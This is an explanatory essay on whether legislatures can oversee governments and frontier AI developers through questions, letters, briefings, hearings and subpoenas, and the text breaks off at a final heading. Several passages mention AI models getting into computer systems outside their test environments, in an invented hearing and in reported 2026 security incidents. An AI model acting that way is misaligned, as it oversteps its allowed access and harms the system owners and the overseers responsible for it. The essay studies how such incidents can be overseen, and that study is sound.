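# Can legislatures oversee governments and frontier AI developers through questions and hearings?

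## What legislatures ask for and who holds the answers

Legislative oversight is a legislature's monitoring of those who carry out its laws or are subject to them. Legislatures mainly oversee the executive, meaning the president or ministers and the departments and agencies under them. Legislators want to know whether a programme works, where the money went, who took a decision and what went wrong. Officials usually hold that information, so legislators must ask for it through questions, letters, private briefings, hearings and formal inquiries. They now also question frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

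The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook from the US Congress's in-house research agency, the Congressional Research Service, traces the first formal congressional investigation of the executive to a coalition of American Indian tribes' defeat of a US force under General Arthur St. Clair in November 1791. A House committee asked St. Clair and the Secretary of War, Henry Knox, to testify, and asked President Washington's administration for its papers. Washington and his cabinet concluded that the executive should release whatever papers the public good allowed and refuse those whose release would injure the public. The House had to rely on Washington, who held the papers, to make that judgment, and on this occasion he cooperated. The episode set two precedents, that an administration complies by default and that a president may withhold some things in the public interest.

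A legislature that oversees by questioning always depends on the people it is judging for much of its evidence. They may have reasons to withhold some of it, and the legislators may not know enough to notice what is missing.

### Why the questioner knows less

Political scientists usually describe the problem as one of a principal and an agent. The principal gives the agent a task but cannot watch everything the agent does, because watching is impossible or too expensive. Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a lecture course at MIT, gives two examples of such pairs, a manager and an employee, and Congress and the federal bureaucracy. The party answering the questions therefore knows more about the matter than the party asking them, which is called information asymmetry.

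Two kinds of trouble follow. An agent may behave worse once the deal is done, as a driver may grow reckless after buying insurance. Economists call this moral hazard. Or people may exploit what only they know about themselves to get the position in the first place, as ideologues may seek out posts in the bureaucracy, which is adverse selection. Questions and hearings mostly go after moral hazard, since they come after the legislature has delegated a task and ask what the agent did with it. (The US Senate's hearings on presidential nominees are an exception.)

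The legislature also partly wanted this gap, because it delegates to people who know more than it does. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, whose model Magazinnik describes, assume that expertise takes effort and that government pays less than the private sector. In their model, officials make that effort only if they get discretion to steer policy, and only officials who care about policy want that discretion. They call these officials zealots and the rest slackers, and conclude that neutral competence does not exist. Real civil services surely employ people who don't fit this model. But if the model is even roughly right, the official best able to answer a legislator's question will often have a stake in how the answer sounds.

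The German sociologist Max Weber thought that officials also widen the gap on purpose. In a 1918 passage that Harper's (2009) translated in *Weber*, he called the "official secret" the bureaucracy's own invention and wrote that bureaucracy welcomes "a poorly informed and hence a powerless legislature". In the German text, he also names parliament's right of inquiry among the things officials fight. In the modern United States, however, disputes over access are the exception, and the executive usually complies with Congress's requests voluntarily, as Selin and Moore (2023) point out in *Keeping tabs on the executive*.

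Voluntary compliance is of limited help because a committee cannot request a record without some idea that it exists. During the Senate's Watergate investigation, the White House adviser John Dean testified that the Oval Office might have a taping system. Committee staff followed up, and another official, Alexander Butterfield, confirmed that it did. The tapes played an important part in forcing President Nixon to resign. The Congressional Research Service notes that they might never have come to light had Congress not already been investigating the break-in.

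Scholars have long disagreed about whether legislators can control officials who know more than they do. Some assumed that officials would use their expertise to mislead legislators, and concluded that delegating power amounts to giving it up. Others assumed that oversight was enough to solve the problem. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, assumed neither and used models to derive the conditions under which legislators can cope with better-informed officials. Questioning probably also works under some conditions and fails under others, so it makes sense to study those conditions rather than reach a general verdict on hearings.

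### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators cannot watch everything, so they also have to decide where to look. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two strategies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to find violations of its goals and deter others. Yearly budget hearings, at which members question agency heads about performance and plans, are an example. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress acts in response to complaints. It sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy.

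The Congressional Research Service cites the 2014 veterans' hospitals scandal as an example of a fire alarm. CNN and the veterans department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported long waits for care and deaths among veterans on the waiting lists. Members of both parties then investigated, and Congress passed a law in response.

McCubbins and Schwartz used the distinction to argue that Congress controls agencies much better than it appears to. As Magazinnik summarises the argument, members want re-election, so they seek credit and avoid blame. Patrols take a lot of time and turn up many problems no constituent cares about. Alarms shift the work of monitoring to interest groups and direct members to problems voters have already noticed. Members will therefore prefer alarms, and because alarms take them almost no effort, they will not neglect oversight.

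The argument treats agencies as rather passive. The political scientist Rachel Potter, whose objection Magazinnik also covers, replies that agencies move first and can set rules that limit their own discretion in ways that suit them. Another weakness, which matters more for AI, is that an alarm depends on someone outside the organization noticing the problem. The veterans had reporters and an inspector general to do this. A security failure inside an AI company's own test systems may have no outside victim, so the alarm would have to come from an employee or the company itself. The low-effort oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz thought would suffice for agencies may therefore do much less for frontier developers.

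A research project at the University of Oslo classes parliamentary questions as "fire alarm" oversight because they are typically a decentralised way of examining the government. The project adds that some questioners have other aims, such as getting a subject onto the agenda or promoting themselves before the next election.

### The instruments

Legislators have several ways to put a question, and the choice affects who has to answer and who gets to hear.

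- An oral question is one that a legislator asks a minister on the floor of the chamber, where the minister answers on the spot. The best-known case is Prime Minister's Questions in the British House of Commons, half an hour every Wednesday when the House is sitting.
- A written question is one that a legislator submits in writing and that a minister must answer on the public record. As Martin, in *Parliamentary Questions and Open Government*, explains, civil servants draft the reply, and a senior official or the minister may then review it.
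- An oversight letter is a written request for answers or documents from a legislator or a committee. It has no legal force of its own.
- A closed briefing is a private session in which officials or companies inform legislators or their staff, with no public record.
- A hearing is a committee session in which witnesses answer legislators' questions, usually in public.
- A committee inquiry is an investigation of one subject that combines evidence and hearings and usually ends in a report.
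- A subpoena is a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents. Individual members of Congress cannot issue one.

A study that counts only hearings can easily misjudge the pattern of oversight as a whole, as Selin and Moore argue. Hearings get most of the attention from the press and scholars, and scholars often use them as a stand-in for all oversight because they are public and easy to count. One of Selin and Moore's examples is the House oversight committee's investigation of a secret Facebook group in which US border agents joked about the deaths of migrants. Over more than two years, committee staff went through posts and emails, drew on reports by the inspector general of the agents' department and used material from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The committee published its findings in a staff report and never held a hearing on the group.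 A former staffer who had worked in both Congress and the White House told Selin and Moore that "hearings aren't really about oversight, they're about politics", though one person's remark proves little.

### Parliaments with a question time, and a Congress without one

In a parliamentary system, the government stays in office only while it has parliament's confidence, and ministers must account to parliament for what they and their departments do. Martin describes how British ministers take turns answering for their departments, while in Canada all available ministers attend question time each day. A minister who fails to answer risks a public rebuke from the presiding officer. Replies go into the official record, where journalists and other members can find them.

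The US Congress has no question time and no written questions, so members write letters, ask for briefings and call witnesses to committees. Agencies answer largely because they depend on Congress, which sets their budgets, renews the legal authority for many of their programmes and, through the Senate, confirms their leaders.

Legislators may not press for answers even when the government has a duty to give them. *Tools for parliamentary oversight* (Yamamoto, 2007), a survey of 88 parliaments for the Inter-Parliamentary Union that did not include the US Congress, cites the union's own guide on how party control affects oversight. According to the guide, when the same party or coalition controls both the legislature and the executive, its members can use their majority to spare ministers embarrassment. When a president faces a legislature controlled by another party, oversight is typically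 rigorous but can easily degenerate into obstruction. A British opposition member therefore has a right to an answer but few votes to enforce it. A US House majority facing a president of the other party has the votes and the motive to press for answers, but has to obtain them by request or subpoena.

### A minister and a company

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An AI company differs from a minister in the first of these, the obligation to explain. An account given without that obligation may be useful, but it isn't accountability in Bovens's sense. His test is whether the actor must come forward or is "at liberty to provide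 any account whatsoever".

A minister easily meets Bovens's definition of accountability. The constitution or long convention requires ministers to explain their conduct, parliament can question their account, and the consequences can include loss of office. A frontier AI developer is a private company and does not routinely have to account to the legislature. It may publish safety reports, brief legislators' staff and send its chief executive to testify. All of this can be informative, but the company chooses what to include, and Bovens does not count that kind of transparency as accountability. A subpoena does create an obligation, but only for one occasion and within legal limits.

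The principal-agent model only partly fits the company. No legislature gave OpenAI or Anthropic the task of building AI models, so there is no delegation to supervise. The information asymmetry remains, and may well be larger than with a government agency, because Congress has no inspector general inside a private company and no budget process that makes it explain itself every year. Bovens does not require the forum to be the actor's principal, and courts, for instance, hold people accountable who were never their agents.

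Selin and Moore include investigations of private industry in their definition of oversight, citing congressional inquiries into AI as an example. They add that such hearings tend to reveal problems on the government's side, even if the only problem is that no statute allows an agency to act. The Congressional Research Service also considers the lessons of its manual generally applicable to private entities. This seems right for questioning technique, since a company can evade a vague question as easily as a minister can. But Congress cannot cut a company's appropriation or vote its chief executive out of office. It can change the law and embarrass people, but otherwise it relies on others to act. Oversight can still be useful under these limits. Bovens observes that ombudsmen and many audit offices also cannot enforce their own findings and leave that to parliament, which can put pressure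 on the minister.

### Four tests of meaningful oversight

A hearing can fill a day, lead the evening news and leave everybody knowing what they knew before. Questioning amounts to meaningful oversight when it passes four tests:

1. It obtains something new, which the legislature did not already have and could not simply have looked up.
2. Somebody other than the respondent can check the answer.
3. The answer comes in time to matter to a decision.
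4. Someone acts on it. This includes deciding, because of the answer, that no action is necessary.

The fourth test is stricter than some scholars would like. Selin and Moore argue that the definition of oversight should not require an effect on the executive's behaviour, since a committee that tries and fails has still been overseeing. That is fair as a definition, but judging whether the effort was worthwhile requires considering its effect.

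An invented exchange shows how an answer can pass one test and fail another. A committee considering a bill that would make AI companies report security incidents hears from a developer's head of security. A member asks how many times in the past year one of the company's models got into a computer system outside its test environment. The witness replies that the company takes security extremely seriously and has a large team working on it. This evasive answer fails the first test because the company's website has the same sentence. The member asks again for a number, and the witness says "three".

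The committee now has new information but cannot check it. The company decided what counted as getting in, and it could count only the cases it had detected. So the member asks for the date of each case and the system owner's name, and the witness promises to send them. With those details, committee staff can call the three owners and compare their accounts with the company's, though they still cannot rule out a fourth case.

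The committee votes on the bill in June. If members get the details the week before, they can use them to decide what the bill should define as an incident. Details that arrive in October are too late for that vote, although a regulator might still want them. If the details arrive in time but nobody on the committee reads them, the questioning meets the first three tests but fails the last.

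## Choosing between written questions, letters, briefings and hearings

How a legislator asks a question partly determines whether the answer arrives before a vote. A written question can produce a figure within days, while a committee inquiry can take most of a year. The method also determines how much detail the reply can include and whether the legislator can follow up immediately.

| Instrument | Duty to answer | Speed | Detail | Follow-up | Public record |
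|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral question | Ministers, by convention | Immediate, if the member gets a slot | Low | Very brief | Yes |
| Written question | Ministers, by convention | Days to weeks | High for figures and dates | A new question | Yes |
| Oversight letter | None in law | Weeks, or never | High, and can bring documents | Another letter | Only if someone publishes it |
| Closed briefing | None in law | Days, once both sides agree | Can include secrets | Immediate | No |
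| Hearing | Witnesses may decline unless the committee can compel them | Weeks | Limited by time and memory | Immediate | Usually |
| Committee inquiry | As for a hearing | Months | High | Over several rounds | Usually a report |

The burden often falls on the side that answers. A British MP can submit a written question from a phone, and the government spends an average of £219 answering it, according to the House of Commons Procedure Committee (2026), which reviews the House's rules. A hearing takes up the time of members and their staff as well as the witnesses.

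### Written questions and the 85% standard

Britain has unusually good evidence on how a duty to answer works in practice, because the Procedure Committee has monitored departments' replies since 2010. MPs can table two kinds of written question. A reply to an ordinary question counts as on time if it comes within five working days. For a named day question, the MP sets the deadline, which can be as early as the third sitting day after tabling. Departments should meet these deadlines for 85% of questions, under the standard set out in the committee's *Written Parliamentary Questions*.

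MPs like written questions mainly because they are fast and almost always produce some reply. Wendy Chamberlain, the Liberal Democrats' chief whip, told the Procedure Committee on 15 April that they were "the guaranteed way of getting a response", and that a letter to a minister often takes several weeks (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative who has reportedly tabled more written questions than any other MP, told the committee on 3 June that he had received replies in as little as four days (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Only 3 of the last 87 oral questions he tabled came up, according to Self's *Government backs overhaul of written parliamentary questions* (2026).

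There is no penalty for breaking the guarantee. *Parliamentary questions* (McCaffrey, 2026), a comparison of legislatures for the Northern Ireland Assembly, found that neither the House of Commons nor the Scottish Parliament can compel a minister to answer. The Commons relies on embarrassment. Its Procedure Committee publishes departments' results and calls in ministers from those that do badly.

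In April 2026 the committee's chair, Cat Smith, wrote to several departments about their results for the 2024–26 session. The figures below come from the website Beyond the Vote, which summarises one exchange of letters in *Correspondence from the Chair to the Department for Education* (2026) and has companion summaries for Health, Housing, the Cabinet Office and Culture. The figures for Education, Health and Housing cover roughly the year to the end of November 2025.

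| Department | Named day, on time | Ordinary, on time | Earlier or later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 49% | 64% | 82% and 90% in July–December 2024 |
| Health and Social Care | 55% | 60% | 60% and 76% when the committee raised the matter in summer 2025 |
| Cabinet Office | 66% | 75% | 69% and 73% previously |
| Housing, Communities and Local Government | 73% | 76% | About 77% overall in January–February 2026 |
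| Culture, Media and Sport | 76% | 73% | 88% and 87% in January–April 2026 |

These are departments the committee was worried about, so they don't represent the whole government. The energy department answered nearly 100% of both kinds on time.

Ministers mostly blamed the number of questions, which had grown. MPs tabled an average of 296 written questions per sitting day between 2010 and 2024 and 604 in the second half of 2025, according to *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026), which the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, submitted to the committee as evidence. Recesses added to the load because the daily limit of 20 electronically submitted questions per MP did not apply then. On 1 September 2025, the day Parliament returned from its summer break, the health department received 544 questions.

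The rise in the number of questions explains only part of the decline in punctuality. Questions to the housing department rose by 169% on 2023–24 and those to the education department by 89%, yet Education ended up much less punctual than Housing. The energy department kept its near-perfect record despite receiving 50% more questions. In the Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 17 June, Tony Foot, the education department's chief operating officer, explained some of the delay. He said staff passed 95% of questions to the right team on time, but drafts were then held up by ministers and their political advisers, who had sent back about 19% of them for redrafting in the second half of 2025. The minister, Josh MacAlister, promised that the department would answer 85% of questions on time by the end of November 2026. His follow-up letter gave the June figure as 72–77%, according to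 the summary on the website Beyond the Vote, *Letter from Josh MacAlister OBE MP* (2026).

### Vague answers and freedom of information requests

A prompt reply may still contain no information. After a poor session, the Foreign Office answered 89% of questions on time from May 2026. Its minister Seema Malhotra described how it did this in the Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 6 July. Staff start sorting the questions at six or seven in the morning. They group similar ones and look for any that the department has already answered, so that it can refer the MP to the earlier answer. Policy teams draft the other replies, political advisers look at the drafts, and a minister approves them.

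A month earlier, Obese-Jecty had said the same department was probably the worst for uninformative answers. He said he had followed references from one answer to another and found, three or four questions back, that the original had not answered him either. Malhotra replied to similar criticism that she reads each of these replies to check that the earlier answer is still up to date. But a circular reply counts as on time if it arrives within five working days, so the department could improve its score without telling MPs any more.

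Opposition MPs gave the committee several examples of replies that did not answer the question. When Chamberlain's party asked about fuel costs for fishing boats, the energy department replied about fuel costs for drivers. A Conservative asked for the value of a severance payment to the former head of the civil service and was told that details would appear in the Cabinet Office's annual accounts. Alex Burghart, who shadows the Cabinet Office for the Conservatives, told the committee that his party had spent about five months asking how the government had used a budget for refurbishing Downing Street. The party then made a freedom of information request, which any member of the public can make, and the government published the details.

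The released records support Burghart's complaint, because they show that the government could have answered. He accepted that ministers may refuse on public interest grounds, but said they should state the ground. Often they say only that they have no plans to publish. People who make freedom of information requests can also appeal against a refusal, but MPs have no appeal process for written questions. Chamberlain said her front bench was submitting more freedom of information requests, largely because of poor answers to written questions.

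The government replied that the number of questions harms the quality of answers. In April 2026 an MP asked Sir Alan Campbell, the Leader of the House of Commons and the minister responsible for relations with it, whether he had assessed the opposite effect, that of the quality of answers on the number of questions MPs tabled. Campbell referred the MP to an earlier government submission and added that higher volume "inevitably has an impact on the quality of the answers" (Parallel Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2026).

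Both effects are plausible, and the data don't settle which is larger. The Hansard Society looked for questions that begin "Pursuant to the Answer of", the usual wording for following up an earlier reply. They made up 5.4% of questions in the first six months of the session, 7.9% in the next six and 6.8% in the last six, so formal follow-ups did not drive the surge. That count misses MPs who start again with new wording. It also misses those who split one question into several short ones, which Chamberlain's colleagues had told her gets more information out of departments. A few very active MPs were not responsible for the whole increase either, since the ten most active submitted about 22% of questions in both halves of 2025.

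Campbell was more forthcoming in person. In the Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 24 June, he accepted that answers to MPs and freedom of information releases sometimes differ and said they should not. He attributed the differences partly to separate systems with different deadlines, but also said that some departments consider how much they need to release when they should consider what reason they have to withhold anything. He also warned departments that a rushed non-answer is short-sighted, because the question will come back.

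### What the inquiry changed

The Procedure Committee opened a wider inquiry into written questions on 24 November 2025, the date recorded with its *Correspondence with the Table Office relating to Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026). The government answered 80,810 questions in 2025, at an estimated cost of £17.7 million. The committee reported on 15 September 2026 and concluded that MPs should use written questions to press for action or to get information they can't easily find in public sources. It was concerned that people were judging MPs by how many questions they asked.

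In return, the committee wanted better answers. It recommended that departments never withhold from an MP information they would have to release under the Freedom of Information Act, and that Parliament publish each department's performance every month on a public dashboard. The dashboard would fill a gap. Campbell was asked in November 2025 how many named day questions departments had answered late, and replied that the government did not hold the figures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2025).

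The committee kept the limit of 20 questions a day and proposed a separate recess limit of 20 questions for a break of up to a week, plus 10 for each further week. That would have allowed each MP 70 questions in the summer of 2026, when seven MPs submitted more than half of the almost 6,500 questions. The government backed the recess limit in its response that November and said Campbell would ask the House to endorse the report and its recommendations. Obese-Jecty accused the government of "hiding from parliamentary scrutiny".

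His objection has some force, because opposition MPs depend on written questions much more than government MPs do. Among MPs who asked any in the second half of 2025, Labour members averaged 34 and the others 124. But the recess limit is generous by international standards. The Hansard Society cites limits of four written questions a month in Germany and two a week in Norway. A recess limit would do little harm if departments also gave fuller answers, since MPs would have less reason to repeat their questions. If the House adopted the limit but departments ignored the other proposals, the government would face fewer questions without having to answer them any better.

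### Letters, and who signs them

Written questions go to ministers, so an MP cannot send one to an AI company. The MP can ask the technology minister what a company has told the government and when, but to question the company directly, the MP must write a letter or ask a committee to invite it. Members of the US Congress must write letters or go through a committee to question either agencies or companies.

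Whether a letter gets a reply depends a great deal on who sends it. Smith's letters of 7 April 2026 also had no legal force, yet all five departments in the table replied within 16 to 30 days. She chairs a committee that can call a minister to explain poor results in public, and the education department had to send a minister. Similarly, a US committee chair can follow up an unanswered letter with a hearing, or with a subpoena if the committee's rules and votes allow it.

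A single member of Congress usually has neither option. Nobody enforces a deadline for answering a member's letter, and no official record lists overdue replies. In 2017 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, took the position that individual members have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or a committee has delegated it to them. On that view, an agency that replies to a lone member does so voluntarily. A company is even freer to decline, because it doesn't depend on Congress for its budget. OpenAI and Anthropic were in that position when legislators wrote to them about their 2026 security incidents.

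Agencies and companies still answer many such letters, partly because the sender may sit on the committee that will write the next bill, or may become its chair after the next election. A senator can also hold up a nomination. The letter can attract press coverage, and a failure to reply is then reported too. This pressure depends on the sender's position and persistence, so a letter from a junior member of the minority party is the easiest to ignore.

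Letters also matter for measuring oversight, and Selin and Moore warn against counting only hearings. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, counted letters as well when it tracked oversight by the House of Representatives. But such a count can include only letters that someone has made public, and it leaves out phone calls and briefings. It also measures effort rather than results, because a letter that gets no reply adds as much to the total as one that produces a thousand documents. Counting MPs' written questions has the same flaw.

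### What a hearing adds

A hearing lets the questioner follow up on an answer immediately. When the Procedure Committee questioned the Foreign Office in July 2026, John Lamont, a Conservative, asked how often ministers and advisers sent draft answers back. Malhotra said 5%. That number meant little without a comparison, so Lamont asked what it had been at the start of the government, and the official beside her said around 14%. The same exchange would have taken two written questions and at least several days.

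Hearings can also turn a general promise into a specific one. In its letter of May 2026, the education department said it would review its systems and send a minister to explain the details. At the hearing in June, MacAlister gave the committee a percentage and a month, which it can now use to judge him.

Hearings are less reliable for figures, because witnesses answer from memory. In June a member asked Campbell how much written questions cost the government each year. He gave a figure only for the health department, which he thought, off the top of his head, was over £1 million, and warned that he might be wrong. The department had told the committee by letter in April that the cost was more than £250,000 a month, or over £3 million a year. In July Campbell wrote to the committee with an estimate of £18.5 million for the whole government in 2025, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the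 Leader of the House of Commons* (2026) summarises. That estimate was also uncertain, because it assumed £230 per answer, an amount he had described in June as a 2012 estimate adjusted for inflation and probably too low. The hearing still helped, because it prompted the letter and revealed how weak the estimate was.

Publicity also has both benefits and drawbacks. Witnesses know that a clumsy sentence may end up on the news, so they prepare safe answers, and members may care more about getting a good clip than a good answer. A hearing suits a question whose answer the public ought to hear from a particular person, but it is a slow and expensive way to get a list of dates.

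### Closed briefings on AI

Congress has also questioned frontier AI developers in private. OpenAI and Anthropic gave classified briefings to congressional staff in April 2026. A briefing on Anthropic's Mythos model followed in May, and Senator Bernie Sanders convened another briefing in the Senate in September.

The best reason to hold a session in private is that a true answer could do damage. Suppose a company's model has found an unfixed flaw in software that hospitals use. The company cannot explain the flaw at a public hearing without helping attackers. In a classified session, it can show staff how the attack works, and they can ask whether it has warned the hospitals. People may also be franker in private about things that aren't secret. An engineer can say "we don't know why it did that" without reading it in a headline the next day, and staff can ask a basic question without embarrassing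 the member they work for.

A private briefing leaves no public record. If a company tells legislative staff in April that it has found two incidents and tells the public in October that it has found one, only the people who were at the briefing can notice the discrepancy. If the briefing was classified, they may not be free to point it out. They also can't share what they heard with an outside expert who lacks a security clearance, though that expert may be best able to say whether it makes sense. A classified briefing can also make later oversight harder, because a member who learned something there has to be careful about asking for it in public.

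Outsiders cannot judge whether the companies were more candid in April than they would have been at a hearing. The case for such briefings therefore rests on trust in the staff who attended and in the companies that chose what to present. Relying on that trust may be reasonable for an unfixed security flaw, but it is much less reasonable for the number of incidents or the date on which a company told the government, because these rarely need to be secret.

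The Sanders briefing suggests that briefings are also useful to members who do not chair a committee. Sanders caucuses with the Democrats, who were in the minority, so he could not schedule a committee hearing or issue a subpoena on his own. Any senator can convene a briefing to raise a subject with colleagues, and those who attend may learn something, but nobody is required to attend or answer questions.

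A committee can keep some of the candour of a closed briefing and still create part of a public record. It can publish the briefing's date, its subject and who gave it. Afterwards it can write to the company with the questions that don't touch on secrets and ask for answers it may publish. The company then has to put at least part of what it said in private in writing, where outsiders can check it.

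### Which instrument for which fact

Legislators should ask for counts, dates, sums of money and the text of policies in writing, so that the respondent has time to look them up and the answer stays available for comparison. A British MP should put a written question to the minister, narrow enough that a vague reply is obvious. If the MP asks "What steps is the department taking on AI security?", the minister can reply with a general statement of the department's commitment. If the MP asks "On what date did the company first tell the department about the incident?", anyone can see whether the minister has answered. A company should get the same question in a letter, preferably from a committee chair and with a deadline.

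Hearings are better suited to finding out reasons and responsibility. A legislator who wants to know why a company released a model despite a warning, or who overruled whom, will probably need to ask several times and adapt the questions to the witness's answers. The committee should get the dates and figures beforehand so that it doesn't spend the hearing collecting them.

A closed briefing is justified when technical details could help an attacker, or when staff need an early explanation before they can frame a sensible question. When the company and the government give different accounts of a sequence of events, a committee needs an inquiry with documents from both.

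## Compelling witnesses and documents

Congress gets most of its information voluntarily, so committees need to compel only those who decline. The power to compel also helps with voluntary requests, because a company's lawyers will probably answer more fully if they think a subpoena could follow.

### The steps from request to contempt

A US committee normally works through these steps and stops when it has what it wants:

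1. The chair invites a witness to a hearing, or staff ask for a briefing. The witness can decline or offer someone else.
2. The chair sends an oversight letter that lists questions and documents and sets a deadline.
3. The committee or its chair issues a subpoena.
4. If the recipient defies the subpoena, the committee votes to report a contempt, and the full House or Senate then votes on it.
5. The chamber refers the case for prosecution, sues in a federal court or, in theory, arrests the person.

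All standing committees in both chambers of Congress can issue subpoenas. Most House committees let the chair do so alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, who is the senior member from the minority party. In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can issue subpoenas without either the ranking member's consent or a committee vote.

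The majority party controls the subpoena power because it supplies the chairs and has the most votes in committee. It also has the votes on the floor, where a contempt finding normally has to pass. Even if the rules let a minority issue subpoenas, recipients would know that the minority could not enforce them.

A committee must keep to the subjects its chamber has assigned to it. In 1953 the Supreme Court sided with a political publisher's official, who had defied a committee investigating lobbying, because his organization had tried to influence only the public. A homeland security committee can therefore safely ask an AI company how its model broke into another firm's computers, but it would have weaker authority to ask what the company pays its staff.

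Someone who receives a subpoena generally cannot ask a court to cancel it in advance. They have to refuse to comply, risk prosecution or a lawsuit, and raise their objections at that point. Courts are more open to a challenge from someone whose records a committee is seeking from a third party. If a committee subpoenaed an AI company's logs from a testing contractor, the company might be able to sue to stop the contractor from handing them over.

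### When a witness refuses

Since 1857 wilful defiance of a congressional subpoena has been a crime, with a maximum sentence of a year in prison. Congress cannot prosecute the crime itself, so the chamber sends the case to a federal prosecutor, who works for the executive. The Justice Department says it may decide whether to prosecute, and it is unlikely to prosecute an official who refused on the sitting president's orders. Congress doesn't get the documents by having someone convicted, but the threat of conviction can lead to their release. During an investigation of the White House Travel Office in the 1990s, Congress received the disputed papers on the day the House was due to vote on holding the White House counsel in contempt.

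A civil suit is better at producing information, because a judge can order the witness to comply and punish further defiance as contempt of court, but it can take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019. The two sides then fought over whether the House could sue at all, and eventually settled. McGahn gave a closed interview in June 2021, after the president he had served had left office.

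Either chamber can also arrest defiant witnesses and hold them until they answer or the Congress ends. Lawyers call this inherent contempt. Neither chamber appears to have used it since the 1930s, but Senator Sam Ervin threatened several times to use it to get Nixon's aides to testify to his Watergate committee.

### What a minority can do

*Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026) lists the tools available to members without subpoena power. They can invite their own witnesses to a hearing. They can move that the committee issue a subpoena, which puts pressure on the majority's members even if the motion fails. In the House, they can introduce a resolution of inquiry, a formal request to the executive for information that the responsible committee must act on by a deadline. A federal law also lets any seven members of the House oversight committee request documents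 from agencies, though the executive disputes that they can enforce these requests in court. Members can also ask the Government Accountability Office to investigate.

Rapallo argues that a minority should use these tools selectively rather than choose between total obstruction and doing nothing. His advice is sensible for overseeing the executive, his subject, but it helps much less with AI companies. Resolutions of inquiry and the seven-member law work only against the government, and the Government Accountability Office mainly audits federal programmes and spending. Against OpenAI or Anthropic, a minority can move for a subpoena, though it will probably lose the vote, and use informal methods such as talking to whistleblowers, holding unofficial hearings and publishing its own reports. A company that ignores the minority's letters normally commits no crime, as Semafor's *Republicans plot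 to counter Democrat probes* pointed out.

### McGrain and Mazars

Two Supreme Court cases define how far Congress's subpoena power extends. In 1924 a Senate committee was investigating why the Justice Department under Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute corruption. It subpoenaed his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio. Mally did not appear, and a Senate officer, John McGrain, arrested him. Mally argued that the Senate could not force a private citizen to testify.

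In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) the Court ruled for the Senate, holding that Congress cannot legislate well without information and that either chamber may therefore compel private people to provide it. Courts should presume that an investigation has a legislative purpose if Congress could pass a law on the subject. The Congressional Research Service quotes the justices' observation that "information which is volunteered is not always accurate or complete".

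In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), three House committees had subpoenaed private financial records of President Trump, his family and his businesses from the accounting firm Mazars and two banks, and Trump sued to stop them. The Supreme Court rejected the rules both sides proposed. It told the lower courts to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how well Congress had shown its legislative purpose, and how much the subpoena would burden the president. The parties settled the dispute over the Mazars records in September 2022, more than three years after the subpoena.

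An AI company can invoke the general limits on subpoenas that the Court restated in *Mazars*, but not the special test in that case, which protects presidents. Congress may not issue a subpoena to put someone on trial, or merely to expose a person's private affairs. A company would struggle to argue that questions about AI security have no legislative purpose while members are introducing bills on the subject. In July 2026, for example, two members proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order AI shutdowns, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (2026).

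### The government's grounds for refusing

Executive privilege is a president's claim to keep certain executive communications confidential. It covers several privileges of different strengths, which administrations tend to treat as one. Courts defer most to claims about military and diplomatic secrets. A committee can overcome the privilege for a president's talks with advisers by showing that the material is "demonstrably critical" to its work. The privilege committees encounter most often is weaker. It protects officials' deliberations before a decision but not plain facts, and it no longer applies when there is reason to suspect misconduct. A committee should therefore make the administration name the privilege it is claiming and hand over the facts separately.

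If the dispute reaches a court, the outcome depends largely on how badly the committee needs the material. The Senate Watergate committee lost its suit for Nixon's tapes, partly because the House already had many of them for its impeachment inquiry and Nixon had released transcripts. In 2021 the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol won access to Trump's White House records. The judges considered its need exceptional, and President Biden had declined to support Trump's claim of executive privilege.

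Public interest immunity is the equivalent claim in Australia and other countries with British-style law. When the claim is made in court, a judge weighs the harm of disclosure against the need for the evidence. Parliaments usually have no judge to do this, so the minister and the chamber can each insist that the final decision is theirs. The Australian Senate ordered in 2009 that anyone making such a claim must specify the harm that disclosure would do. Calling a document confidential or advice to government is not enough. Ministers still made these claims over Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

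German legislators can take the government to the Federal Constitutional Court for refusing to answer their questions. Green members of the Bundestag, the lower house, had asked about Deutsche Bahn, the state-owned railway, and about the supervision of banks around the 2008 financial crisis. The government withheld much of the information. On 7 November 2017, the court ruled that the government had violated the members' rights by refusing without adequate reasons. It held that ministers must answer for companies that the state wholly or mostly owns. A confidentiality clause in a contract or an ordinary statute cannot by itself limit parliament's right to an answer, because any limit needs a basis in the constitution. The government must also explain a refusal well enough for parliament to judge it.

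The ruling does not oblige a private AI company to answer the Bundestag. Under its reasoning, however, a minister could not withhold the terms of an AI contract from parliament merely because the ministry had signed a confidentiality clause. The government would still have to weigh the supplier's business secrets, which have some constitutional protection, and it could give members the sensitive parts in confidence. The judgment came about seven years after the questions, far too late to affect the decisions the members were asking about.

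The Congressional Research Service concludes that an agency probably cannot legally refuse to give Congress information on the ground that it is classified. Members don't need security clearances, but their staff do, and the executive maintains that it decides who needs to know. Committees usually settle these disputes by accepting redactions, meeting in closed session or reading the documents at the agency.

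### Whether AI companies have fewer ways to refuse

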